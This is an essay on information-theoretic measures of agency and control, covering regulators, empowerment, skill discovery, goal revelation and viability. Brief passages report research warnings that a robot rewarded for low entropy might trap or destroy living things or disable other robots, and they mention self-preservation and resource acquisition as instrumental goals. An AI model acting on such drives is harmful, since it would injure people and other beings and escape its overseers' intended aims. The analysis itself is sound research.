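Reducing uncertainty doesn't always require information. A spring that shuts a door removes all uncertainty about whether the door is open, without detecting whether it was. That is why the theorem includes ΔH_open. But if the stabiliser had a clamp that produced a sharp picture whatever the hand did, ΔH_open would be 1 bit, even if the stabiliser never used the clamp. The theorem would no longer show that a perfect stabiliser needs information.

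ΔH_open can also be negative. In a chaotic system, where small differences grow, every available action may increase the uncertainty. If even the best action increases it by λ bits per step, the controller has to gather at least λ bits per step to stop the uncertainty from growing. Touchette and Lloyd simulate one such system and use a feedback controller to hold it near an unstable point for a hundred steps. The erratic motion returns as soon as they switch the controller off.

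Entropy measures only how much the result varies, so it doesn't distinguish success from reliable failure. A stabiliser that always corrects in the wrong direction blurs every picture, yet it gets the same two scores as one that blurs none. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Jean-Charles Delvenne and Henrik Sandberg later extended the analysis to other cost functions. But choosing a cost function brings back the need to specify a goal.

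### Ashby and the good regulator

The idea that regulation requires information goes back to the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. In the simplest form of his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different actions to match the disturbances it has to cancel. If no single action gives the same result for different disturbances, then H(Z) ≥ H(D) − H(A). Variety isn't sufficient, however. The stabiliser that corrects at random has a full bit of variety in its actions but removes no uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem accounts for this failure because it counts only the variety that depends on the disturbance, I(D;A).

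Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. The outcome depends on the state of the regulated system and on the regulator's action. Their main step is a lemma that, in any given state of the system, every action an optimal regulator might take leads to the same outcome. Suppose instead that, in some state, the regulator might take either of two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one action to the other, in at least one direction, would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, so the regulator would not have been optimal.

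The lemma implies that every optimal regulator in Conant and Ashby's setting has a control information of 0. If every action that the regulator might take in a given state has the same outcome, knowing the action adds no information about the outcome once the state is known. The stabiliser's score of 0 therefore does not depend on the numbers chosen for the example.

Conant and Ashby conclude from the lemma that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. They call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "as seen through a mapping". This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. They acknowledge that other regulators may do equally well, but dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. Their definition of a model also includes a regulator that takes the same action in every state, if no other regulator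 would do better.

Conant and Ashby also disagree with Kennaway about what a regulator should sense. The camera stabiliser senses the disturbance, while a simple thermostat senses only the result. They consider sensing the result inferior, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. In their example, nerves in a cow's skin detect a blast of icy air, and its blood gets warmer without first cooling. Kennaway replies, in effect, that a regulator that works only from the causes it senses will leave all other causes unopposed, so it has to sense the variable it controls. Both points seem right. A regulator that responds only to errors can't be perfect, so its control information won't reach exactly 0, but Kennaway's simulated controller worked this way and came close enough to hide its effect.

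Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace the claim that every good regulator is a model with one that holds for all good regulators. They prove that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it does and senses. The observer decides which joint states of the system and its environment count as good. The system is a good regulator if there is some set of good joint states that the system and its environment never leave once they are in it. For each internal state of the system, the observer can list the environmental states that occur with it in this set, and treat the list as the system's belief about its environment.

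Because the theorem is so general, the belief may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer can credit it with only one belief, which never changes, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Predictive information can help distinguish the two, because it is 0 for the doorstop and positive for a detective whose findings determine where she goes next. However, the theorem doesn't make the control score more reliable.

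### Setting the action and setting the memory

An experiment avoids the problem of successful regulation. The experimenter disconnects the stabiliser's output, chooses each correction by tossing a coin, and records the jerk as well as the picture. Given the jerk, the correction determines whether the picture is sharp, so the control information is 1 bit whatever the stabiliser's error rate was. Both the coin and the record of the jerk are necessary. Without the record, the corrections would appear to have no effect, like presses of the toggle button.

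Both the perfect stabiliser and the thermostat in the draughty house have only one usual action in each situation, so the experimenter should choose actions with the frequencies that the system uses across all situations. The thermostat's control information is then 0.091 bits instead of 0. The stone still scores 0, so this version avoids the imaginary actuator that gave the stone 2.32 bits of empowerment.

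An experimenter should replace the regulator's action, not just add to it, because a working regulator will mostly cancel a small added influence. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat turns the heating down. This cancellation can also help detect regulators. If a disturbance that ought to affect something has hardly any effect, a regulator may be at work, and the next step is to look for whatever is counteracting the disturbance. Kennaway credits this method to earlier work, where it is called the Test for the Controlled Variable. The test requires knowing what the disturbance ought to do, and a small effect doesn't prove that there is a regulator, since a nail can also hold an object still.

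Predictive information doesn't need this repair, provided it isn't conditioned on the present sensory input. If it were, a stabiliser whose sensor still shows the jerk during the correction would score 0 at every error rate, like any other reflex.

Neither change reveals that the box's dial and cable are separate channels. Setting the box's outputs at random would still show 1 bit of control information, because the cable still works. To detect separate channels, the experimenter has to set the internal state at random, with its usual overall frequencies, and measure how much information this state gives about the later external state, given the present external state. This quantity is through-information, measured with the memory set by the experimenter.

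| System | Predictive information (bits) | Control information, action set (bits) | Through-information, memory set (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabiliser, never wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stabiliser, wrong 10% of the time | 0.531 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Stabiliser, wrong half the time | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Working box | 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Working box with a 10% slip | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| Box with dial and cable | 1 | 1 | 0 |

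Setting the stabiliser's memory at random breaks its connection with the jerk. The memory then determines the correction except when the stabiliser makes an error, and the correction determines the picture. The through-information is therefore 1 − h(e), which is highest for the perfect stabiliser and 0 for the random one, so it ranks them correctly.

Setting a memory is easy in a simulation, but in an animal it is usually much harder than moving a limb. The experiment also creates combinations that never occur naturally, such as a memory of a jerk to the left during a jerk to the right. If the stabiliser had a safety circuit that shut it down whenever its memory and sensor disagreed, the experiment would mainly measure that circuit's effect.

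Where the experiment is possible, through-information (the last column) could almost replace the other two scores. In these examples the action depends only on the memory, so through-information can be positive only if both of the other scores are. But a value of 0, like a minimum of 0, doesn't show what is missing, so we need the other two scores to distinguish the coin-flipping box, the box with the cable cut and the box with the dial.

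## Competence and intrinsic motivation

High through-information shows that something inside a system affects the outside world, but not that the system was trying to produce that effect. Suppose a tourist orders dinner from a menu in a language she can't read. The line she points to determines her dinner, so her choice may carry several bits of information about it. But she lacks competence, so she may still get tripe when she wanted soup.

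The psychologist Robert White made competence a central idea in the study of motivation with *Motivation reconsidered* (1959). He defined competence as the ability to interact effectively with the environment, according to DiBello's summary, *competence motivation*. He also proposed a drive towards it, "effectance motivation", a tendency to explore and influence one's surroundings. White was arguing against theories that explained behaviour as the relief of deficits such as hunger. As Deci and Ryan (2000) point out, those theories could not explain curiosity or play well. A child banging a saucepan, for example, is relieving no obvious deficit.

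White's definition of competence covers both having an effect and having the right effect. The tourist example shows why it helps to separate the two, so "competence" here means only how reliably a system brings about the outcomes it aims at.

### Having influence, seeking it and succeeding

Having influence, seeking influence and reliably achieving an aim are different properties of a system. Someone who sneezes during a concert affects the audience without seeking to. A toddler who presses the buttons of a remote control with no batteries is seeking influence but has none. A commuter who only wants to get home can reliably get there without seeking any further influence.

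The two-score test measures only whether a system has influence. The working box passes it even though the box acts on random bits and isn't trying to bring about any outcome.

Testing whether a system seeks influence requires watching where it goes. Empowerment is a property of a program's situation, not its behaviour, and Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two ways a program can pursue it. The program can use more of the influence its present situation offers, or it can move to a situation that offers more. If the agent on the square grid leaves every walled corner we put it in, it may be seeking the greater empowerment of the open grid, but it would do the same if its food were in the middle. We would have to move the food to tell whether the agent was seeking empowerment or food.

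An agent that uses more of its available influence can look quite aimless. If the result of each action is certain, actions give the most information about the next state when the agent chooses at random among those with different results. Belikov notes that an agent can do this without leaving a small area.

Testing for competence requires knowing what the system aims at, which is exactly what the two scores were meant to avoid.

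### Drives based on knowledge and drives based on competence

Robot designers faced a similar choice when they tried to build White's ideas into machines. *What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) classifies ways to give a robot intrinsic motivation, meaning a drive to do things for their own sake. Their *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* builds on that paper and restates its formulas.

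A knowledge-based drive rewards the robot according to how its expectations compare with what it senses. The simplest version rewards prediction errors, but a robot with this drive might watch a leaf in the wind forever. A better version rewards a decrease in prediction errors. The robot can still get this reward without learning anything if it can turn from the leaf to a white wall, which is easier to predict. Oudeyer and Kaplan therefore compare errors only between similar situations.

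A competence-based drive requires the robot to set itself a goal g, such as a position for its arm. When its time runs out, the robot measures the distance l(g) between the goal and what it achieved. The reward can be its progress since the last attempt:

reward = l(g) at the last attempt − l(g) now

The robot gets no reward for a goal it has already mastered or one at which it never improves. Other models use the probability of success instead of a distance, according to *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*.

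Oudeyer and Kaplan also describe morphological drives, which reward relationships between sensor and motor channels at a given time, such as several channels changing together.

They class empowerment as knowledge-based, but it fits that category poorly. A robot may need a model of the world to calculate its empowerment, but the calculation doesn't compare a prediction with what happened. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, argue that a program can have control without understanding, because some programs learn which actions bring reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. Empowerment isn't competence-based either, since it involves no goals.

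Control information has the same problem, and it also depends on external states that the robot may be unable to sense. A robot could use it as a reward only if sensor readings replaced those states. Predictive information is closest to the morphological drives, because Oudeyer and Kaplan allow a channel to be an internal variable. But it relates an internal state to a later action, while their measures relate the simultaneous values of channels. It would also make a strange drive, since the working box already gets the highest possible reward.

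The poor fit is not surprising, since the typology sorts rewards that a robot calculates for itself, while the two scores are measurements that an outsider makes. But Oudeyer and Kaplan count a drive as intrinsic only if it doesn't depend on what the channels mean, which excludes a drive to find food. The two scores don't depend on meaning either, so an investigator can calculate them from unlabeled columns.

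### Skills that an observer can tell apart

Researchers in machine learning have trained programs to acquire influence without giving them a task. The method is called skill discovery, and it uses a hidden variable Z, the number of the skill in use. One round of training has four steps:

1. The program draws Z at random, say from the numbers 1 to 8.
2. It acts for a while according to a policy that depends on Z and on what it observes.
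3. A second neural network, the discriminator, looks at the state S′ that the program has reached and gives a probability q(z|s′) for each skill.
4. The program receives the reward log₂ q(z|s′) − log₂ p(z), where z is the skill it really used and p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. The discriminator then adjusts its guesses.

The program earns most when each skill leads somewhere that gives the skill away. On average, the reward is a lower limit on the mutual information between skill and result. To see why, write angle brackets for an average over many rounds:

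I(Z;S′) = H(Z) − H(Z|S′) = H(Z) + ⟨log₂ p(z|s′)⟩

Nobody knows the true probabilities p(z|s′), so the discriminator's guesses q(z|s′) have to stand in for them. Guesses can match the true probabilities but can't beat them on average, because ⟨log₂ p(z|s′) − log₂ q(z|s′)⟩ is never negative. Therefore

I(Z;S′) ≥ H(Z) + ⟨log₂ q(z|s′)⟩ = ⟨log₂ q(z|s′) − log₂ p(z)⟩.

With eight equally likely skills, H(Z) is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If each skill leads to a different place and the discriminator identifies the skill with certainty, q is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the lower bound is 3 bits. The true value can't be higher, because Z has only 3 bits of entropy. If the skills lead to only four places, with two skills for each, the discriminator can do no better than q = ½, and the result is 2 bits. If the skills lead to eight different places but the discriminator assigns the correct skill a probability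 of only 0.8, the lower bound is 3 − 0.32 = 2.68 bits, although the true value is still 3. A poor discriminator can therefore cause us to underestimate a program's influence, but not to overestimate it.

Gregor and colleagues gave the discriminator the start and end points of each attempt. They trained thirty skills on a grid where, after each step, the agent had a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction. The agent learned to use the skills to reach different parts of the grid despite the pushes.

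Another of their grids shows that the original definition of empowerment can seriously underestimate the empowerment of an agent that can observe its position. A safe corridor opens into a square patterned like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe moves, and on the other only up and down are. A wrong move sends the agent to a cell from which it rarely escapes. Safe moves sometimes fail, so an agent that follows a fixed list of moves soon loses track of which colour it is on. The original definition considers only such fixed lists, so it gives the square a low empowerment, which falls further as the lists get longer. An agent maximising empowerment under this definition would stay in the corridor. An agent using the trained skills, which respond to its position, crossed the square safely.

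Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, applied the method to simulated robots, with two changes. The discriminator received every state along the way, and the program received an additional reward for acting as randomly as it could while remaining recognisable. A two-legged robot learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. On two standard control problems, some of the skills solved the task even though the program had never received the task's reward. A four-legged robot, however, learned many ways to walk along a curve but none to walk in a straight line.

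Eysenbach and colleagues also kept the skill probabilities p(z) fixed, as *IR-VIC* (2019) later did. Gregor and colleagues' method can raise the probabilities of skills that are already easy to recognise. In Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison, it soon used only a handful of skills, and the others got no further training. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found a separate fault in a version of Gregor and colleagues' method without an explicit skill variable. When actions have uncertain results, this version's reward is biased, which can greatly reduce the influence the program acquires.

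I(Z;S′) is closely related to through-information, because Z is one of the program's internal states and can affect the result only through the program's actions. Drawing Z at random is equivalent to having an experimenter set a system's memory. Skill discovery therefore trains a program to increase its through-information, measured for one internal variable with the memory set. The discriminator receives states and not actions, so skills are not rewarded for differing only in actions that have no effect. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a robot arm gripping a cup. If the cup doesn't move, an onlooker can't tell how hard the arm is squeezing it.

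What counts as a result still depends on where the boundary is drawn. A simulated robot's state includes its posture, so a robot that did nothing but lie down in eight different poses could score 3 bits. Those 3 bits measure influence on the outside world only if the boundary surrounds the controller and excludes the body.

A program trained this way seeks influence by construction, but it isn't necessarily competent, because a skill number isn't a goal. Falling over earns as much reward as running if it looks different from everything else the program does. The method also can't simply be used to test unknown systems, because someone would first have to work out which internal variable corresponds to Z.

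### Control as keeping things still

The mutual information that skill discovery maximises can also be written as

I(Z;S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|Z).

The program should reach many different states, which makes the first term, H(S′), large, and each skill should have a predictable result, which makes the second term small. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) instead proposes that a program should make H(S′) small too, because it treats low entropy of the states that occur as a sign of control.

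A well-known difficulty with this proposal is that a program designed to make its observations predictable can sit in a dark room and look at nothing. Rhinehart and colleagues therefore compute the entropy of the program's beliefs about the whole environment, including the parts it can't currently see. In their example, a goat wanders out of view, and the program becomes less certain where the goat is. The program has to find the goat to reduce this uncertainty, and has to build a fence to keep it low permanently.

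Merely being certain is not enough. A program rewarded for certainty alone has no reason to prevent changes that it can predict. Rhinehart and colleagues instead compare the present belief q(z) about the hidden state z with q̄(z), the average of all the beliefs so far in the episode:

reward = ⟨log q̄(z) − log q(z)⟩

The first term is high when the program estimates that the world is in a state it has usually been in. The second term rewards some uncertainty, to encourage exploration. A separate policy explores situations that the program's model predicts badly, because the program has no reason to control something it has never encountered.

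They tested the reward in several simulated environments. In one, a wall separates an empty room from a room with moving particles, and the program can permanently stop any particle it finds. In another, a box bounces around a three-dimensional room, and the program can freeze it or trap it against a wall. The third is a shooting game in which monsters approach from all sides. The table gives averages over 150 episodes for each method, from three training runs.

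| What the program maximised | Particles stopped | Time with box captured | Monsters shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy of visited states | 95% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Unsurprising observations | 25% | 46% | 7.6 |
| Information gained about the hidden state | 0% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Empowerment | 0% | 49% | 16.2 |
| Nothing (random actions) | 61% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Comparison policy with privileged information | 98% | 95% | 28.0 |

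The program rewarded for unsurprising observations often stayed in the empty room. The program rewarded for gaining information found the particles and watched them, but did not stop them. In the shooting game, the low-entropy program did as well as the comparison policy, which was trained on the game's score.

These results show that the reward works in the environments Rhinehart and colleagues chose, but the researchers count stopping things as control, which is also what the reward encourages. A stopped particle can never move again, so if control instead means being able to put the particles in many different places, the successful program gave up control by stopping them. That may be partly why the empowerment program stopped no particles, though its estimate of empowerment, made from images, may also have been poor.

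The two ideas of control can be reconciled, because skill discovery measures how much influence an agent has available and low entropy measures what the agent does with it. For example, a householder who can set the heating to eight different temperatures, but always leaves it at 19 degrees, has 3 bits of influence available and keeps the entropy of the temperature at 0.

As a test for agency, low entropy has one clear advantage over control information, in that it can reveal a perfect regulator, whose control information in a record is 0. But the surroundings of a stone in a cave also have low entropy, so an investigator would have to compare the entropy with what it would have been without the system. In the two-room experiment, the entropy of the particles' positions was 0.22 with the successful program and 1.19 with random actions, so the low entropy was mostly due to the program.

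Rhinehart and colleagues warn that a robot with this drive might trap or destroy living things, since an animal that can't move is easy to predict. Several such robots in one place would probably try to disable each other.

### How far actions reveal goals

None of these measures involves the tourist's soup. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect influence to success by treating the goal itself as a hidden variable. They consider a person with one of N possible goals and a robot that is supposed to help her but doesn't know which goal she has. They define goal revelation as I(G;ξ), the information that the sequence of states ξ gives about her goal G. They prove that

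B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ empowerment,

where every quantity depends on the starting state. I(A → ξ) is the directed information from her actions to what happens, and B is a floor that depends on how often she would achieve each goal if she pursued it.

Each inequality has a fairly simple reason. Empowerment is the most directed information that any behaviour could produce, and her actual behaviour is one of the possibilities. (Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let her respond to what she sees, which avoids the problem with fixed lists of moves.) Her goal can affect what happens only through her actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about her goal than her actions contribute. For the floor, imagine an onlooker who always guesses that she wanted whatever she got. If she usually succeeds, the onlooker is usually right, and a result called Fano's inequality turns the error rate into a minimum amount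 of information. In the simplest case, where she fails in a fraction x of attempts, averaged over her possible goals, and no outcome satisfies two goals at once,

B = log₂ N − h(x) − x log₂(N − 1),

or 0 once she does no better than chance.

Suppose a passenger on the ground floor wants to go to one of eight upper floors, all equally likely, and presses one of eight buttons.

| Lift | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Floor from success, B (bits) |
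|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the floor on the button | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Goes to a random wrong floor one time in ten | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Every button wired to the wrong floor | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Stuck, but with five working light switches | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximised the passenger's empowerment would choose the stuck lift, because there she can set five lights in 32 ways. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a similar case with four goals, three steps and a board of seven switches that are useless for every goal. The board has 9 bits of empowerment and a goal revelation of 0. An alternative that lets the person achieve any of her goals has only 3.70 bits of empowerment.

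An assistant that maximised goal revelation would avoid the stuck lift, but it couldn't tell the working lift from the wrongly wired one. An onlooker who knew the wiring could work out which floor the passenger wanted from where the lift stopped, even though the passenger would be on the wrong floor. The tourist with the menu is in much the same position. This doesn't matter in skill discovery, where nothing is lost if skills 3 and 5 swap numbers, but it matters a great deal when the goals being swapped are a person's.

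Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in only 58% of the environments. This setup favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was wrongly wired.

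If the goal is part of the internal state M, goal revelation is a kind of through-information. The chain then shows that competence guarantees influence, but not the reverse. This gives the test for agency some support, because a system that reliably achieves many different goals must have at least a certain amount of through-information.

The guarantee disappears if the system has only one aim. With N = 1, the goal has no entropy, so the floor is 0 however well the system does. A thermostat fixed at 19 degrees is an example. If the thermostat has a dial, an investigator can avoid this problem by turning it to eight settings and checking whether the room's temperature reveals which one is in use.

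The proof also needs strong assumptions. The person, the robot and the onlooker all see the complete state, and the goals that the person can achieve within a limited time form a known list. Calculating the floor requires knowing how she would behave if she had different goals, so the robot needs a model of her. In the wrong-wiring case, she must also keep pressing the same buttons, whereas most passengers would work out the new wiring after a few rides.

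Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second lower bound that avoids some of this. It allows goals to overlap and needs only two averages from a log: how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, and how many of the listed goals each outcome satisfies. For the lift that errs one time in ten, it gives the same 2.25 bits. But someone still has to record which floor each passenger wanted.

They report that the language model Claude did the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction. But the main inequalities rest on long-established theorems, so readers can check them without relying on the model.

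### Agency as curiosity and empowerment

The last proposal makes seeking influence part of the definition of agency. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, defines an agent as something that sustains itself through a balance between curiosity and empowerment. Curiosity drives it towards situations that its model predicts badly, and empowerment towards those where it has many options with predictable results. This resembles what White called effectance motivation, which also combined exploring with influencing.

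Kapelko starts from a puzzle. Some definitions require an agent to be unpredictable, while others require it to be good at optimising. But a perfect optimiser always does the best thing, which makes it predictable. Kapelko's answer is that the agent's behaviour depends on everything it has experienced, so nobody could predict it from its goal alone. The definition takes the form of a sum that an agent minimises:

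A = α L_curiosity + β L_empowerment + γ L_mesa

The last term stands for any separate goals that parts of the system have developed. α, β and γ are weights.

The evidence for this definition is weak. Kapelko lists six goals that would help with almost any other goal, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and assigns each to curiosity, empowerment or both. But empowerment is designed to be useful for almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that the list fits. Kapelko acknowledges that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

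The mathematics has problems too. An agent is supposed to maximise its empowerment, so including it in a sum to be minimised requires a negative weight, which Kapelko doesn't mention. Kapelko also claims that the sum is smooth, partly on the grounds that the maximum of a smooth function is smooth. That isn't true in general. The larger of x and −x has a sharp corner at 0, although x and −x are both smooth. The claim that agency tends to emerge quickly in training depends on the sum being smooth and convex, and Kapelko gives no argument that it is convex.

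Even with better mathematics, the definition would exclude some obvious agents. A lighthouse keeper who wants neither to learn anything new nor to have more options is still an agent when he climbs the stairs to light the lamp. Kapelko's measure of agency wouldn't help with an unknown system either. It compares the reward the system maximises with the reward an ideal agent would maximise, so an investigator would first have to know what the system wants.

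## Non-agents that pass, and the further conditions proposed

Kapelko's definition excludes a lighthouse keeper who is plainly an agent, whereas the two-score test can accept objects that hardly anyone would call agents. Some of these objects pass even when an experimenter sets their actions and internal states by hand, so careful experiments don't prevent this mistake.

### A toy drummer, a hot stone and a thermostat

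A wind-up toy drummer is driven by a wheel with four positions. Pegs at two neighbouring positions make the drummer strike its drum, and it rests at the other two, so it repeats a pattern of two strikes and two rests. The internal state is the wheel's position, the action is striking or resting, and the external state is whether the drum sounds.

Half of the actions are strikes, so H(A) is 1 bit. The wheel's position determines every later action, so the predictive information is 1 bit, the highest possible. Whether the drummer has just struck or rested, the next action is a strike half the time, so hearing the drum now doesn't reveal what the drummer will do next, and the control information is also 1 bit. If an experimenter turns the wheel to a random position, the through-information is 1 bit too.

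Testing more lags only strengthens the toy's result, because its predictive information stays at 1 bit until the spring runs down. Conditioning on the present sensory input removes the score of a pure reflex, but has no effect on a toy without sensors. Conditioning on a longer history would remove the toy's score, since the next beat can be predicted from the last two, but it would also exclude a keeper who lights a lamp every evening. The toy scores perfectly because a fixed sequence of movements predicts what comes next as well as a decision does.

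The hot stone doesn't even need a list. Suppose campers heat a stone in a fire for a different length of time each evening and carry it into their tent. The core temperature is the internal state, the surface temperature is the action, and the air temperature is the external state. If two quantities follow a joint bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with correlation r, their mutual information is

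I = −½ log₂(1 − r²).

If the core temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with the surface temperature ten minutes later, the predictive information is −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.2 bits. If, among evenings when the air starts equally cold, the surface temperature has a correlation of 0.9 with the air temperature an hour later, the control information is also about 1.2 bits. If the core and surface temperatures are just as correlated among those evenings, the core temperature and the later air temperature have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives about 0.77 bits of through-information.

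These scores are higher than the working box's, and a correlation of 0.99 would raise each of the first two to 2.8 bits. Dividing by H(A) doesn't help, because the entropy of a temperature depends on how finely the thermometer measures it. Unlike the barometer case, this one has no hidden common cause to remove, because the core heats the surface and the surface heats the air. Anything that stores something and slowly releases it can pass in the same way.

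In the draughty house, the thermostat's control information is 0 in the log but 0.091 bits when an experimenter sets the heater, so the thermostat can pass a low threshold. It is disputed whether this is a mistake, as it would be for a hot stone. Abel and colleagues conjecture that an agent is anything with both plasticity and empowerment, which would include the thermostat, but other definitions exclude it.

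### A timetable mistaken for a choice

The toy, the stone and the thermostat produce the actions they are scored on, but a system can also be scored on something it doesn't do. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) describes a system whose actions have no effect, because an outside schedule, which is either 0 or 1 at each step, determines the next state of the world. The system's empowerment is 0 if the investigator treats the schedule as part of the surroundings, since every action then leads to the same distribution of outcomes. It is 1 bit if the investigator records the schedule as the system's action.

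This error is about whose action it is, so setting the supposed action by hand doesn't expose it. That test rules out a barometer, because pushing its needle doesn't bring rain, but changing the schedule does change what happens next.

The first score can reveal the mistake if nothing inside the system predicts the schedule. But suppose a timer rings a school bell in half of all lessons, on an irregular timetable that the caretaker has memorised, and the pupils go outside when it rings. An investigator who records the bell as the caretaker's action will find 1 bit of predictive information, because the caretaker's memory predicts the bell, and 1 bit of control information, because the bell sends the pupils outside. The investigator has to interfere with the caretaker's memory to find the error. If the caretaker is told the wrong timetable, the bell still rings at the usual times, so the through-information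 measured while setting the memory is 0.

Tsiokos adds a second check to avoid confusing movement with control. It uses a system that changes over time but has only one possible action, and the system's empowerment is 0 over one, two and three steps.

### Persisting and making a difference

Tsiokos also argues that a lasting system must exist before we can ask what difference it makes. He uses "agenthood" for the existence of such a system, with a boundary and a range of possible actions, and "agency" for the effect of its actions on what happens outside it.

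To measure the two separately, he simulates a system that moves around a ring. It can go left, go right or repair itself, each action has a cost, and it can only take actions that its budget covers. Noise sometimes damages an internal bit, which a repair restores. He measures persistence in three steps:

1. Start with all the states that count as safe, such as those with some budget left.
2. Remove every state in which no affordable action is certain to keep the system within the remaining states.
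3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The remaining states form the viability kernel. From any of them, the system can stay safe indefinitely, regardless of the noise. Tsiokos measures the difference the system makes by its empowerment over its position on the ring, counting only sequences of actions that it has the resources to carry out.

| Version of the system | States in the viability kernel | Median empowerment over two steps (bits) |
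|---|---|---|
| Full version | 64 | 1.661 |
| Effect of a move doesn't depend on timing | 64 | 1.122 |
| More noise | 64 | 1.153 |
| Repair sometimes fails | 64 | 1.557 |
| No repair | 0 | 0 |

In the full version, the effect of a move depends on when the system makes it, so going left and then right can lead somewhere different from going right and then left. Removing this order dependence lowers the empowerment by about a third but leaves the kernel unchanged. Over a single step, where order can't matter, both versions have an empowerment of 1.05 bits. In a separate experiment, Tsiokos tests the system at three levels of skill. Higher skill makes its moves more reliable, and its empowerment rises from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits. These results show that a system's influence can change while its ability to persist stays the same.

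Tsiokos's results don't show that influence requires persistence. The version without repair appears to lose both at once, but he takes the median empowerment over the states in the kernel and counts it as 0 when the kernel is empty. The same convention applies to his 8-by-8 grid of noise levels and repair costs, where the kernel and empowerment collapse together.

He also tests whether the system still behaves like a stable object when the description leaves out the damage. For each combination of position, budget and phase (a two-step clock), he finds the most common combination two steps later, then repeats the search from there. A combination passes if both searches give the same result. Without repair, every combination fails, and with repair, every one passes. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the version without repair moves right at every step, and constant movement could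 by itself prevent the position from settling. The paper's summary table also lists a version without repair in which no combination fails.

Requiring persistence would exclude the toy drummer, since it can't wind its own spring, but not necessarily the hot stone. If the stone counts as viable as long as it is in one piece, nearly all its states are viable, and it doesn't have to do anything to stay in them. If it counts as viable only while it is hot, it won't stay viable for long. Somebody has to decide which states count as viable, and that is not very different from assigning the stone a goal.

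### Responding to what happens

Researchers have proposed several other conditions that could supplement or replace the two scores. The table shows how each condition treats the three cases and gives an example of an apparent agent that the condition might exclude.

| Condition | Toy drummer | Hot stone | Thermostat | Apparent agent it might exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to its surroundings | Fails | Passes | Passes | Someone solving a sliding-tile puzzle |
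| Adapts if its actions have different effects | Fails | Fails | Fails | A trained program that has stopped learning |
| Needs information to survive | Fails | Fails | Fails | A patient on life support |
| Is best described by a goal | Fails | Fails | Borderline | Someone with only one yes-or-no choice |
| Generates its own regulation | Fails | Fails | Fails | An exact artificial copy of a bacterium |

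Responsiveness is the least demanding. Abel and colleagues suggest that a machine whose inputs can't influence its outputs probably lacks agency altogether. Plasticity, their measure of this influence, is positive if and only if, at some step i,

H(A_i | past actions) > H(A_i | past actions and observations).

A system has plasticity only if knowing what it has observed sometimes makes its next action easier to predict, even for someone who already knows all its past actions. Abel and colleagues prove that a system has zero plasticity if its actions depend only on how much time has passed, or only on its own earlier actions. Both are true of the toy drummer, so it has zero plasticity.

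This rule need not exclude a pianist who plays a memorised piece with earplugs in. Abel and colleagues let the investigator choose one period for observations and a later one for actions, so last year's lessons can count as an influence on today's performance. The toy drummer has no such history, because the manufacturer put the pegs in its wheel before it had observed anything.

Plasticity is always zero in surroundings with no randomness. Suppose someone solves a sliding-tile puzzle that always starts in the same arrangement. She studies the tiles before every move, but her earlier moves fully determine their positions, so observing them adds no information to a record of those moves. Abel and colleagues explain that a system has nothing to react to if its surroundings couldn't have turned out differently. Shuffling the tiles at random before each attempt would make her plasticity positive.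 Another remedy they suggest is to measure how observations influence a system's beliefs or memory instead of its actions. A solver who can remember only the last few arrangements may find the puzzle unpredictable even if it follows strict rules.

Requiring responsiveness doesn't exclude the hot stone either. Sunshine on the tent warms the stone's surface, and the surface warms the air, so information flows both ways. A higher threshold wouldn't help much, because a stone's surface temperature can follow the temperature around it very closely.

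### Adapting when the consequences change

The stone responds to its surroundings but not to the consequences of what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe does as well as something trying to block it, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

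The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chooses with probability 0.75 and slides to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left.

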